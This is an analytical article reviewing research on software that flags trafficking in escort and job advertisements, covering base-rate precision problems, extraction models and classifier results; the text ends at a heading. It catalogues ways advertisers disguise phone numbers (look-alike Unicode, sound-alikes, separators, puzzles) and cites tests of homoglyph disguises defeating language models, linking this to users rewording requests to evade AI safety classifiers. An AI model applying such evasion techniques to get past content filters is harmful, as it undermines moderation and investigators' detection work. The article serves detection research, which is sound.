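# How traffickers disguise online advertisements, and what this teaches about detecting misuse of AI systems

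## How are online advertisements searched for signs of trafficking?

Human trafficking means recruiting, moving or holding people by force, fraud or coercion to exploit them. Traffickers can use online advertisements to reach both customers and new victims. Police forces, charities and researchers therefore use software to search escort listings and job offers for the few that an investigator should examine. Some advertisers respond with obfuscation, which means writing text that people can read but software processes incorrectly. Companies that offer AI models to the public have a related problem. They flag harmful requests with classifiers, which are programs that give a text a label or a score, and some users reword their requests to avoid being flagged.

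### Trafficking, sex work and two kinds of advertisement

The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000) defines trafficking by an act, a means and a purpose. The act is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person. The means include force, threats, abduction, deception and the abuse of a position of vulnerability. The purpose is exploitation, in sex or in other work. Trafficking does not have to involve crossing a border. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the US definition. Prosecutors must show force, fraud or coercion if the victim of sex trafficking is an adult, but not if the victim is under 18.

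Consensual sex work is the sale of sexual services by adults who choose to sell them. It is illegal in the United States except at licensed premises in ten Nevada counties, but it is not the same as trafficking. People disagree about where the line between the two is. Radačić, writing for a United Nations working group, says two polarised ideological positions have dominated the debate. Kjellgren (2022), in *Good Tech, Bad Tech*, cites writers who hold that sex work and trafficking cannot be told apart, but agrees with others who place trafficking at the extreme end of a continuum of exploitation.

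This dispute also complicates software searches, because the coercion happens outside the advertisement. Justice Department officials told GAO that advertisements rarely, if ever, indicate that trafficking is taking place. A listing that a trafficker writes for a victim can be word-for-word identical to one that an independent escort writes for herself.

Two kinds of advertisement matter here, escort listings and job offers. Escort listings offer a person's services to buyers, sometimes disguised by phrases such as "time and company" or by the front of a massage business. Traffickers use job offers to find the people they will exploit. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) quotes the UN's drugs and crime office, which lists fraudulent employment agencies and fake promises of education and work among traffickers' usual methods.

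GAO cites figures on online trafficking from the Human Trafficking Institute, a non-profit that tracks US federal prosecutions. In 2019, defendants found buyers mainly through the internet in 390 of 466 active sex trafficking cases (84%), and they recruited 231 of 631 victims online (37%). Both figures leave out cases where public sources did not give the method, and prosecutions may differ a good deal from trafficking as a whole. The recruitment figure also covers every kind of online approach, not only job advertisements. Researchers have designed most of their search software for escort listings, and all the systems described below work on those.

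### From Craigslist to thousands of sites

In 2010 Craigslist, a general classifieds site, was the leading American site for commercial sex. Seventeen state attorneys general put pressure on the company over prostitution and trafficking, and that September it removed its "adult" section. Buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, a rival classifieds site, which led the market until federal authorities seized it on 6 April 2018. Five days later a new law, usually known as FOSTA-SESTA, made it a federal crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The seizure and the law came so close together that GAO does not try to separate their effects.

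Many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mostly to Europe. No single site took Backpage's place. Some of the trade went to "hobby boards", where buyers review escorts, and to "sugar dating" sites, which arrange paid relationships. Of 27 platforms that GAO examined in November 2020, 19 were advertising sites, five were hobby boards and three were sugar dating sites.

When Backpage closed and advertising moved to foreign sites, police lost a company that had generally answered legal requests for information. Requesting evidence from a foreign government can take months or years. A 2019 FBI document recorded a significant drop in the bureau's ability to find victims and perpetrators after the closure. The data also got worse as spam and scams increased on the advertising sites, perhaps because the new operators could not attract or pay for staff able to screen listings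 as Backpage had. Kejriwal (2026), in *Turning the web against sex traffickers*, counts hundreds of millions of sex advertisements in North America alone, spread over thousands of websites.

The largest collection of advertisements in the research literature belongs to a group at the University of Alabama. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses over 240 million advertisements that the group gathered between June 2020 and February 2025. That is roughly 140,000 a day, close to the 150,000 a day that Rodriguez Perez gives for escort advertisements on the internet. The collection contains only 19.8 million different texts, so the average text appears about twelve times. This repetition makes it harder to count advertisers but much easier to connect them.

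### The search, step by step

*Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of how such a search works. It describes a system the team built over three years in Memex, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that developed search engines for parts of the web that are difficult to search. Later systems use different components but follow much the same order of steps.

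Programs called crawlers visit advertising and review sites and save copies of their pages. The Memex crawlers saved more than 100 million documents, mostly from Backpage, Craigslist and one large review site. Prosecutors in New York and California have also used saved advertisements as evidence in court.

Other programs then extract the phone number, place, date, images and plain text from each saved page and store them in separate fields of a record. Names are hard to extract because "Rose" or "Summer" in a listing may be a person's name or just a word. Freeman and colleagues describe a tool for this called NEAT (Name Extraction Against Trafficking), which combines hand-written rules, a dictionary of names and a language model. It can add to its dictionary as advertisers change their habits.

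Software groups advertisements that probably have the same author or operator, because a single advertisement seldom reveals much. A group may show a woman advertised in a new city every few days, or one phone number used for several women. The software looks for shared phone numbers, similar wording and matching pictures. To match pictures, it compares perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from an image that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits it.

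Freeman and colleagues linked their whole collection this way, building a network of 19.8 million texts and 88 million image codes joined by 255 million connections based on the advertisements. The network split into about 1.9 million separate clusters, each of which they treated as one person or group, plus one huge "giant component" that clearly did not belong to a single advertiser. Copying probably explains much of this component. Hundman and colleagues note that advertisers reuse text and images across personas, and each reused photograph can join two clusters that have nothing else in common. However, linking only on phone numbers and text misses connections that the images would supply.

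**Scoring.** The next program estimates how much attention each group of advertisements deserves. Hundman and colleagues write this task as a function, *f*(*C′*), which takes a small set of advertisements, *C′*, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They deliberately call the number a risk score because only a real-world investigation can confirm whether a group involves trafficking. To train the function, they needed examples with and without trafficking. Police forces supplied phone numbers from known or suspected cases. For the examples without trafficking, the team relied largely on groups picked at random, on the assumption that trafficking is rare. The quality of such labels is a serious problem.

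In detailed conversations with the researchers, police officers asked for specific clues that they could weigh for themselves, and showed little interest in the score. The researchers therefore added indicators, which are features of an advertisement that people believe make trafficking more likely, such as movement between cities, risky services or several women in one listing. They were building these into DIG, a search system that more than 200 US law enforcement agencies already used.

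An investigator reviews what the software has found and decides whether to go further. Police Chief Magazine's *Debunking Conventional Wisdom* describes two ways police use escort advertisements. Officers who already have a tip or an open case search for advertisements connected with it, while others start from the advertisements and choose targets for a sting operation. The stings have typically found few victims for the number of advertisements searched, and some agencies have stopped running them. Searches that start from a case have a better record. Hundman and colleagues credit DIG and the other Memex tools with helping in at least three trafficking prosecutions within a year, one of which ended in a sentence of 97 years to life.

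### The tools police use

Accounts of how American police search these advertisements mostly describe two products. One of them, Spotlight, concentrates on children. It was built by Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, which announced that the tool was moving to a new home under Kristin Boorse, who had run it for ten years (Thorn, 2024). It now belongs to a separate non-profit, also named Spotlight. According to *AI puts Spotlight on victim identification* (Runyon, 2025), the tool has more than 8,000 users in the United States and Canada. It matches images and uses AI to predict tags for the content, so that investigators can prioritize likely juveniles.

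Traffic Jam, a tool from the company Marinus Analytics, began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its founder, Kennedy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2020 that police in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used it, and that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children used it to work through some 10,000 reports of child sex trafficking a year. According to a company profile published by XPRIZE, Traffic Jam uses machine learning to rank leads and facial recognition to look for missing children.

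Neither organisation has published how its software decides what to show, or how often it is wrong. Both instead give totals for victims. Runyon credits Spotlight with a role in identifying over 26,000 since its launch, and Kennedy gave an estimate of 6,800 for Traffic Jam over two years. Kjellgren objects that such figures mean little when outsiders don't know what counted as a victim, which indicators the software used, or at what point a person was labelled a victim. Kjellgren also argues that trade secrecy makes the products impossible to assess.

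Marinus rejects part of this criticism. In VentureBeat's *How AI can fight human trafficking*, Marinus spokesperson Jones says that Traffic Jam "is not a black box", that it explains the connections it makes, and that people review the results throughout. That may well be true for a detective using the software, who can see that two listings share a photograph, but it doesn't help outsiders find out how many innocent people the software flags for each victim it finds.

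### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it matters most to the officer who follows up the flags because it indicates how likely each one is to be worth investigating.

Suppose that a police force collects 100,000 advertisements, of which 1,000 (1%) involve trafficking. Its detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 800 of the 1,000 trafficking advertisements and misses 200. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000 advertisements, which is 4,950. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged advertisements involve trafficking, so the precision is about 14%.

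The cause is the base rate, the share of real cases among everything the detector examines. If *p* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small, there are so many innocent advertisements that even the small fraction wrongly flagged can outnumber the real cases. The table shows a few variations, each for 100,000 advertisements.

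| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 5.5% | 80% | 5% | 4,400 | 4,725 | 48% |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 400 | 4,950 | 7% |

Perfect recall barely helps, but cutting the false positive rate to 1% helps a great deal, as does a higher base rate. The 5.5% in the fourth row is a 2015 estimate, cited by Rodriguez Perez, of the share of escort advertisements that involve trafficking. The true share is unknown, so nobody can say with confidence which row describes a working detector. Searches that start from a tip do better than stings partly because the tip has already ruled out most innocent advertisements, which raises the base rate.

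Published test results can hide these problems. Hundman and colleagues judged their system by a common measure, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so a detector can score well on this measure and still overwhelm its users with false flags.

A false flag wastes police time and can harm the person flagged. Kjellgren points to sex workers whom the authorities have wrongly labelled as victims and then raided, arrested or even deported. Linking listings reduces the work somewhat, since one phone number may account for dozens of flagged listings, but it can also spread one mistake to everything a person has ever posted.

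The last row of the table assumes that traffickers disguise their advertisements well enough to halve the detector's recall, while everyone else writes as before. The number of flags falls only from 5,750 to 5,350. Officers therefore have almost as many advertisements to read, with half as many victims among them, and the number of flags gives them little sign that the detector is missing more.

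## How are escort advertisements altered to defeat software?

The phone number is often the most useful detail for linking escort advertisements. *Character-Based Models for Adversarial Phone Number Extraction* (Chambers, Forman and colleagues, 2019) cites several systems in which it was among the most important inputs. Advertisers who want calls can't easily leave the number out, so some write it in a form that people can read but software can't.

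Extraction fails first, when the software finds no phone number or a wrong one. If it finds none, it may not link the listing to the others in its group, so the scoring program receives a single unremarkable advertisement. A wrong number can be worse, because it may link the listing to a stranger.

Software often finds no phone number in an advertisement. Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *IDTraffickers*, applied two extractors, one of them a neural network built for disguised numbers, to 513,705 Backpage advertisements from 2015 and 2016. They found phone numbers in 202,439, about two in five. Many of the rest may have contained no number, so the shortfall doesn't measure how often numbers were disguised. The team still had to discard these advertisements, because it was using shared numbers to work out who had posted each one.

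### Six disguises for a phone number

Chambers and colleagues at the US Naval Academy sorted the disguises they found into six types. The table shows each type applied to the same invented phone number, 202-555-0147.

| Disguise | Invented example | Why extraction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Words for digits | two02 five55 01fourseven | A pattern that expects ten digits finds six |
| Sound-alikes | too oh too 555 oh won for 7 | "Too", "won" and "for" are not in a list of number words |
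| Look-alike letters | 2O2 S5S Ol47 | The O, S and l are letters, so the run of digits breaks off |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 202 5Ƽ5 0147 | The middle "5" is a foreign letter with a different code |
| Inserted separators | 202..call 55//me 5=01 now 47 | The program cannot tell which digits belong together |
| Puzzles | 202 555 01(3+1)7 | The 4 is not in the text, and the reader has to work it out |

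Some of these alterations are easy to counter. Rule-based extractors use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, perhaps a hyphen, three digits, perhaps a hyphen, four digits". A programmer can usually catch "four" or "foUr" by adding a list of number words to the pattern. Sound-alikes are harder to list because an advertiser can always invent another spelling. Chambers and colleagues give the examples "twenny" for twenty and "juan" for one.

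Advertisers swap look-alike letters and digits in both directions. Turning every letter I into a 1 repairs some phone numbers, but it doesn't fix words such as "f1ve", where the 1 stands for a letter and isn't part of the phone number.

Unicode gives each character in the world's writing systems its own numerical code. It had about 138,000 characters in 2019, many of which look like a Latin letter or a digit. The "Ƽ" in the table marked a tone in an old alphabet for Zhuang, a language of southern China. A person sees a slightly odd 5, but a program receives a code unrelated to the code for 5. Nobody can list every such resemblance by hand, and an ordinary neural network doesn't solve the problem, because it has learned nothing about characters missing from its training examples.

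The separators placed between the digits of a phone number range from stray punctuation to whole phrases. One Backpage advertiser wrote the digits normally but spread the three parts of the number through a sentence of sales talk. Extra digits work even better as separators, because nothing obvious marks them as digits the program should ignore. Puzzles are the hardest for software, though Chambers and colleagues found few of them.

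Software can handle several of these disguises with one rule each when they occur alone. But advertisers combine them, so the rule for each disguise must also allow for the others.

### Emojis and code words

When advertisers use emojis or code words, a program may extract the text perfectly but still miss its meaning, because the search for indicators fails. For example, a program that searches for the phrase "new in town" finds nothing if the advertiser uses an aeroplane emoji instead.

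Whitney, Elkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Use of EMOJIS in Online Human Sex Trafficking Ads*, examined 8,744 Backpage advertisements posted in southern California in February and March 2017. Because they had no confirmed trafficking cases for comparison, they split the advertisements by whether they contained keywords that earlier research had linked to trafficking, and checked whether certain emojis were more common alongside those keywords. They had presented an earlier version of the work as *Don't Want to Get Caught?* (2018).

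Some emojis were more common in advertisements that also used words with a related meaning. The study interprets each rose emoji as $100. It appeared in 15.4% of the advertisements that used price words such as "donation" or "roses", and in 6.3% of the others. Emojis of money bags and dollar signs showed no clear link with price words. The aeroplane emoji was more common alongside words about movement between cities. Three emojis that the study links to under-age victims were only slightly more common alongside words such as "young", "new" and "girl". The most frequent of the three appeared in 7.9% of advertisements with those words and 6.5% of those without. Nearly half of all the advertisements contained at least one of these words, so the words are weak evidence of age.

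Whitney and colleagues conclude that emojis have replaced keywords for prices, under-age victims and restricted movement, probably because police had learned the keywords. Their data give this little support. The rose emoji appeared in far more advertisements than price words (565 against 136), but one month of listings cannot show whether the words had become rarer. They also treated opposite results as support for their theory. When an emoji appeared alongside keywords, they took this as a sign that the two shared a meaning. When the rose was slightly less common alongside words about youth, they suggested that traffickers were using emojis in place of the words.

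The study also found that requiring four or five indicators in one advertisement cut the 8,744 to an average of 35 "potential cases", but nobody investigated whether any of them involved trafficking. One of the researchers told KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, that they wanted about five indicators because a single one produces many false positives from legitimate sex workers. *Improving Sex Trafficking Victim Identification*, by Lugo-Graulich, Meyer and colleagues, used advertisements with known outcomes and found that commonly shared indicators do not necessarily predict trafficking.

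The much larger Alabama collection provides better evidence that the vocabulary is wide and perhaps changing. Freeman and colleagues trained language models on its texts. These models represent each word or emoji as a list of numbers, and items that occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. The researchers looked up the 50 nearest neighbours of the crown emoji, which police associate with a person under a pimp's control. Several were already on published lists of suspicious emojis, but others were not, which suggests to them that the code is larger than people had thought or has changed since. However, similar surroundings don't prove a similar meaning, and some of the neighbours may be plain decoration.

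Escort advertisements contain much more decoration than ordinary writing. When Saxena and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in their Backpage advertisements, about 47% of the labels went to punctuation, emojis, spaces and random characters, compared with 10.6% and 12.4% in two collections of more ordinary writing. Language models trained on ordinary writing are therefore less suited to these advertisements, even when the advertiser was not trying to hide anything.

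### The customer still has to call

With all these methods, advertisers "can't obscure the text too much, or nobody could call them", as Chambers and colleagues put it. Disguises lose advertisers some business, because a buyer who has to solve a sum may dial the wrong number or move on to the next listing. That may be why puzzles are rare. A new code word also confuses buyers who haven't learned it yet, as well as the police.

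The limit still leaves advertisers plenty of room. A buyer or a detective can spend half a minute working out one number, but doing this for the about 140,000 advertisements that the Alabama group collects each day requires software. The limit also helps the software's designers, because whatever a customer can still make out must be somewhere in the text. If "Ƽ" works as a 5 because of its shape, a program that receives the shape may recognise it.

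### Training software on disguised numbers

Chambers and colleagues began with 250,000 advertisements from the escort sections of Backpage and Craigslist, which the Global Emancipation Network had collected. The team set aside about 180,000 that consisted of a single line with a plain phone number. It ran the best existing extractor, TJBatchExtractor, on the rest and kept only the advertisements in which the extractor found no number. Student volunteers then read these and marked about 200 disguised numbers.

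That is less than 0.3% of the roughly 70,000 advertisements with a written description. The figure excludes every disguise that the extractor decoded, so disguise in general was more common. But disguises that completely defeated the standard tool were rare, at least in this crawl.

Two hundred examples were too few for a reliable test, so the team added about 200 more by asking students to invent numbers that would defeat the extractor. Of the resulting 390, the team used 140 to adjust its models and held back 250 for the final test. The team calls all of them "real-world" examples, although about half came from students, who, unlike advertisers, didn't need customers to be able to read the numbers.

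TJBatchExtractor scored 0% on the test because the team had kept only advertisements that defeated it and then added numbers written to defeat it. *An Entity Resolution approach to isolate instances of Human Trafficking online* (2015) reports that the same tool found 99.5% of phone numbers in 1,000 randomly chosen escort advertisements. Both figures can be right because most advertisers write their number plainly, so the few who don't barely affect the average.

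**Artificial training examples.** A neural network needs far more than 390 examples, so the team wrote a program to produce 100,000. For each one, the program started with a random ten-digit number and applied a series of changes, each with some probability. It could insert punctuation or English words, swap a digit for a similar-looking letter, or replace it with an English word, a Spanish word or a sound-alike. It could then disguise the letters of the new word, so that a 2 might become "too" and then "To0". The program did not produce puzzles, but many of its results were harder to read than real advertisements.

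The simplest network processed up to 70 characters in order, condensed them into one summary, and used that to predict all ten digits of the phone number. It soon learned to predict the beginning and end of a number but confused the middle digits, whose position shifts with the length of the disguise. A better design added a conditional random field (CRF), a method that gives every character a label. In "too-5", the "t" is labeled "start of a 2", each "o" is "rest of a 2", the hyphen is "not part of the number", and the 5 is "start of a 5". Separators then interfere much less, because the model can label them as not part of the number.

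The CRF model recovered all ten digits of 48.2% of the test phone numbers. The best model without a CRF recovered 43.5%, or about twelve fewer of the 250 numbers. The CRF model's answers needed fewer than two corrections on average, but even one wrong digit gives an investigator a different phone number. A later table in the same paper lists the CRF model's test score as 58.1%, which the main results give as its score on the 140 development examples. The later table appears to repeat the wrong column, so 48.2% is the figure to use.

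The models did much better on artificial numbers, recovering about 98% of them. Real advertisers and students used tricks, or mixtures of tricks, that the program had not produced. So a disguise that looks harder to a person may be easier for a model if it resembles the training examples.

To deal with unfamiliar Unicode characters, the team drew each character as a 34-by-34-pixel picture and gave the network these pictures instead of character codes. At first this did not help, because every plain 3 produced the same picture and the network memorised it. The team then varied the pictures during training by shifting, stretching, lightening, darkening and slightly rotating them, so the network had to learn what the shapes had in common.

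For a harder test, the researchers replaced 10% of the characters with look-alikes that had never appeared in training. The CRF model recovered 17.6% of these numbers without images, 14.6% with unvaried images, and 33.3% with varied images. The paper's summary calls this an 89% improvement, which is correct relative to the 17.6% recovered without images, but the improved model still failed on two thirds of the numbers. The researchers also chose the replacements at random, whereas an advertiser would presumably choose those that customers find easiest to read.

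### Finding the number on a whole page

These tests gave the model short texts that contained little besides a phone number. A real page also includes ages, heights, weights and prices, whose digits are not part of any phone number. Two members of the team took on this harder task in a follow-up, *Extracting Phone Numbers from Adversarial & Visually Corrupted Text* (Forman and Chambers, 2021). They first retrained the models on disguised numbers with scraps of real advertisements on either side. They then moved a window along the page and had the model predict a phone number at each position. For each window, they multiplied the probabilities the model gave to its ten predicted digits, and they kept the window with the highest product.

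This located the right part of the page 95% to 99% of the time, so the main difficulty was still decoding the number. In the final test, the researchers replaced increasing shares of the characters with unfamiliar look-alikes. The table shows the share of numbers the models recovered completely from full advertisements at each stage.

| Characters replaced | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
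| None | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 12.2% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 10.5% |

Images made almost no difference with the advertisements as people had written them. They helped only when the researchers added look-alike characters themselves, so their usefulness to the police depends on how often advertisers use such characters. Neither paper measured this, or how many people could still read the altered numbers. At 50%, some customers might well have given up trying to read them too.

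Forman and Chambers say that moving from short snippets to full pages reduced accuracy by only 6%, but that figure compares scores on development examples. The final test scores fell further, from 48.2% in the first paper to 39.3% in the second, although the two tests did not use the same examples. The full-page set contained only advertisements from the web, without the students' inventions.

The researchers also tried a ready-made system for recognising handwritten letters and digits, hoping it would cope better with odd shapes. With 30% of characters replaced, it recovered 2% of the numbers in short passages, while their own image model recovered 27.4%. The system apparently did poorly because handwriting is too different from printed Unicode characters.

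### What newer language models can do

These networks were small even for their time. Nobody seems to have published tests of a current large language model on disguised phone numbers from escort advertisements, so the evidence must come from similar tasks.

Software has little difficulty extracting phone numbers that are written plainly. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 extracted 98% of the undisguised phone numbers from a set of invented personal web pages, and that language models beat regular expressions and other traditional tools at extracting almost every kind of personal detail.

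*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) includes a closer test, in which models had to restore sentences after a program had swapped letters for similar characters. GPT-5, which is no longer among the newest models, restored 91% of them exactly, and GPT-4 restored 79%. Four small models that the researchers ran on their own computers restored between 0% and 12%. The task is hard partly because language models process text in tokens, chunks that often contain several characters, and so have no direct access to single letters. GPT-5 dealt with this by spelling the text out as it reasoned, and used about 7,700 tokens per example, compared with about 330 for GPT-4. At GPT-5's rate, processing 140,000 advertisements a day would take roughly a billion tokens daily. An agency could avoid most of this by skipping repeated texts and plain numbers.

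The characters in a disguised phone number may be harder to recognise than those in a disguised sentence, because nearly any digit can follow any other. In "h3llo", the other letters make it obvious that the 3 stands for an e, but a model reading a phone number has to recognise each character without that help.

Recent models still have trouble with some unfamiliar characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests whether models can moderate Chinese text disguised with similar-looking characters. In one set-up, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 67.5% on the original text to 54.8% under the most damaging of three disguises, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost only about four points. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of how teachers might make exam questions harder for AI to answer, reports that popular models read many look-alikes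 as the original characters, but also found a version of the digit 7 that people read easily and most of the models could not identify.

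## How do deceptive job advertisements avoid notice?

A trafficker who posts a false job offer has to deceive readers as well as software, whereas an escort advertiser who disguises a phone number wants customers to be able to read it. The false offer names a job, a wage and a way to apply, as an honest one does. Software can process every word correctly and still find nothing wrong, because the deception lies in what the advertisement claims and what it leaves out.

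Recruiters also lose nothing by disguising an advertisement with ordinary wording, whereas escort advertisers lose some customers when they use odd spellings. But the high pay and free housing that recruiters offer to attract applicants can still make an investigator suspicious.

### Fieldwork with an African organisation

For *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online*, Moyo, Gunes and Jirotka (2025) worked with a non-profit that looks for traffickers' job offers on one social media platform in one African country. They do not name the organisation, platform or country, because traffickers might change their tactics if they knew. The lead researcher spent about 12 hours a day for two months reading posts in 14 job groups, and passed 40 suspicious posts to the organisation. The researcher also watched its investigators work for eight days, interviewed staff and studied 15 case files.

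Here is an invented advertisement with many of the signs they describe. A famous restaurant chain needs 200 cashiers, cleaners and guards. Applicants need no experience, the pay is excellent, and the employer provides a room and free transport to the interview. Anyone interested should leave a WhatsApp number in the comments.

Investigators would distrust nearly everything in a typical deceptive job advertisement. Well-known companies rarely recruit in the online groups where these advertisements appear, and few employers hire hundreds of people through one post. A single advertisement for several unrelated jobs is also unusual. Dropping the requirements and offering pay far above the normal rate both attract more applicants. A recruiter who offers to cover visas and flights can later treat the cost as a debt and use it to control the worker. Other warning signs include spelling mistakes,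 emojis of money or flags, and links to fake job pages.

The borrowed company name hides who is recruiting, but the pay and the free room are bait, and an expert notices them first. Someone who knows local wages can see that the offer is unrealistic, while a person who has been out of work for a long time may not know, or may be desperate enough to try. Some posts drew more than 200 comments within a few minutes.

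After someone responds to an advertisement, the conversation moves to private messages or WhatsApp, where outsiders can't read it. Instead of advertising, some recruiters read posts by people looking for work and contact them directly, sometimes inviting them to interview at a company they never applied to. Software that searches advertisements can't detect these approaches.

### How investigators check an offer

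The investigators check the advertisement against other sources. They look up the company in a public register and sometimes ask it whether it posted the job. They also use an app to find the name connected with the phone number, and compare the pay with what the industry normally offers.

The investigators then call the recruiter, posing as applicants, and ask questions that an honest employer would answer differently from a trafficker, such as whether it matters if the applicant has no right to work in the country. Every suspected trafficker they called during the researcher's visit said it didn't matter. The investigators also call people who have responded to the advertisement, to find out what the recruiter has told them and to warn them.

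Earlier cases also help identify deceptive advertisements, because recruiters often repost an old one with slight changes or reuse a company name or phone number. Their accounts can look odd too, with few connections, nothing but job posts, and either no photograph or one of a well-known model.

Missing details can hinder these checks more than false ones. An investigator can look up a false company name, but has much less to work with if the advertisement names no company. The organisation does not work with the police, so it can only warn people. It takes on a case only if it has contact details for the recruiter and at least one possible victim, so it never examines many suspicious offers whose recruiters and applicants exchange details in private. Staff do everything by hand, so they don't have time for many of the others either.

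This evidence has limits. A "confirmed" case is the organisation's own judgement, although two senior staff members review each case independently and a third decides if they disagree. Staff find cases by looking for signs they already know, so they may miss recruiters who avoid those signs. Get-rich-quick schemes in the same groups often look much like trafficking offers, and the fieldwork did not measure how often honest employers' advertisements show the same signs.

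### Most advertisements can look suspicious

Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg (2020), in *"Spotting the signs" of trafficking recruitment online*, examined 430 advertisements on a major Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad and found at least one commonly used indicator of labour trafficking in 98.4% of them. The researchers suggest that some indicators may simply be common features of this labour market. For example, an honest employer who hires from abroad may well offer housing.

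A program that flagged every advertisement with at least one indicator would have flagged about 423 of the 430. The African organisation avoids this by looking for combinations of indicators. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) also argues that risk comes from combinations, and criticises earlier studies of job advertisements for counting indicators by hand without testing whether they predicted exploitation.

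### Job advertisements that share a number with an escort site

In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on such lists. They started from the observation that traffickers sometimes use the same phone number to recruit people and to advertise sexual services.

Researchers began with 96 job advertisements on Craigslist and used them to find 11 other sites. Ten were Chinese and Russian job boards for work in the United States, and one was an escort site that shared a phone number with a Craigslist job advertisement. They collected the advertisements on these sites, extracted the phone numbers and searched for each one on Google. They then sorted the websites in the results into types, partly by keywords such as "escort".

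The team labelled a job advertisement "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort site, and "safe" otherwise. After removing duplicates, the team had 85,841 advertisements in English, Chinese and Russian, of which 2,816 (3.3%) were risky. Of the risky advertisements, 1,605 came from the original collection, and the team added the rest from Google results that contained the same phone numbers.

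This label is a proxy for confirmed knowledge of which cases involve trafficking. A massage business may advertise on an escort site without trafficking anyone, if it hires adults who know what the work involves. "Safe" means only that the search found no match, so it includes any trafficker who uses a separate number for recruiting or sends people to farms or factories. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that honest businesses may reuse numbers across sites, and they describe their labels as signs of risk rather than confirmed trafficking.

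To check the labels, people read 420 of the advertisements and looked for signs such as vague duties, promises of high pay and requests to make contact elsewhere. They found at least one sign in 239 of the 250 advertisements labelled risky (95.6%) and in 9 of the 170 labelled safe (5.3%).

The difference is large, but the figure for safe advertisements is hard to reconcile with the 98.4% from Lithuania, especially as Zhou and colleagues cite that study as a source for their signs. The American job boards may carry more detailed advertisements, or the readers may have applied stricter definitions. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the readers knew how each advertisement was labelled. Knowing the labels could have influenced their judgements. The check shows only that risky advertisements look suspicious, since nobody investigated what happened to the people who applied.

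One risky advertisement in the paper is for masseuses in Atlanta aged 43 or younger. It promises more than $10,000 a month and a single room, but gives few other details. A safe one, for a shop assistant selling beauty products, lists a starting wage, medical insurance, a retirement plan and the name of someone in human resources. Both give a phone number, which is normal in some trades. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which childcare, restaurant and massage jobs relied on phone contact much more than jobs in information technology did.

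### Single models, language models and a vote

The team removed phone numbers from the text so that its classifiers could not memorise them. Two language models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-8B, turned each advertisement into a long list of numbers representing its content. Four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks, learned to use these lists to separate risky advertisements from safe ones. The team trained them on two samples, one with equal numbers of risky and safe advertisements and a larger one in which it set the risky share at 20%. This produced 16 combinations. The final system classified each advertisement by a majority vote of all the models.

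For comparison, the team also gave advertisements to general-purpose language models that had not been trained for the task. In one version, the team only asked the model to look for signs of trafficking or forced labour. In the other, it also gave the model examples and a set of rules that counted an advertisement as risky if it had at least two warning signs, such as no named employer or unclear pay. The table shows the share of advertisements each method labelled correctly.

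| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single trained models, equal sample | 87–91% |
| Single trained models, larger sample | 80–92% |
| Majority vote | 94% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12% without rules and examples, 81% with them |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% without, 42% with |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 81% without, 79% with |
| Gemini | 63% without, 63% with |

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common. In the larger sample, a program that labeled every advertisement safe would be right about 80% of the time, as good as the worst of the trained models. Zhou and colleagues do not state which sample they used for the language models, so the language models' scores are hard to judge. They write that rules and examples consistently improved the results, but in their table Gemini did not improve and DeepSeek got slightly worse.

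Moyo and colleagues had recommended language models for this work because they need few labelled examples. The scores give little support to that recommendation, but the comparison was uneven. The trained classifiers had thousands of examples to learn how advertisements with a shared phone number tend to read. The language models had to look for signs of trafficking, but the team marked their answers against the phone-number label, so it counted as a mistake when a model correctly recognised a trafficker who used a separate number.

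Zhou and colleagues report inconsistent results for the vote. Their text gives 99% precision and 94% recall for risky advertisements, but their table gives 96% precision and 99% recall. The table also lists an F1 score of 96%, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The figures in the text produce this score, but those in the table produce 97%, so the text is probably right. The table doesn't specify whether its figures are for risky or safe advertisements, which might explain the difference.

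Even 99% precision might not hold outside the test. If half of the test advertisements were risky, the figures in the text imply that the vote wrongly flagged about 1% of the safe ones. At that rate, in the full collection, where only 3.3% of advertisements are risky, the vote would flag about 790 wrongly and 2,650 correctly, a precision of 77%.

### What the classifier may have learned

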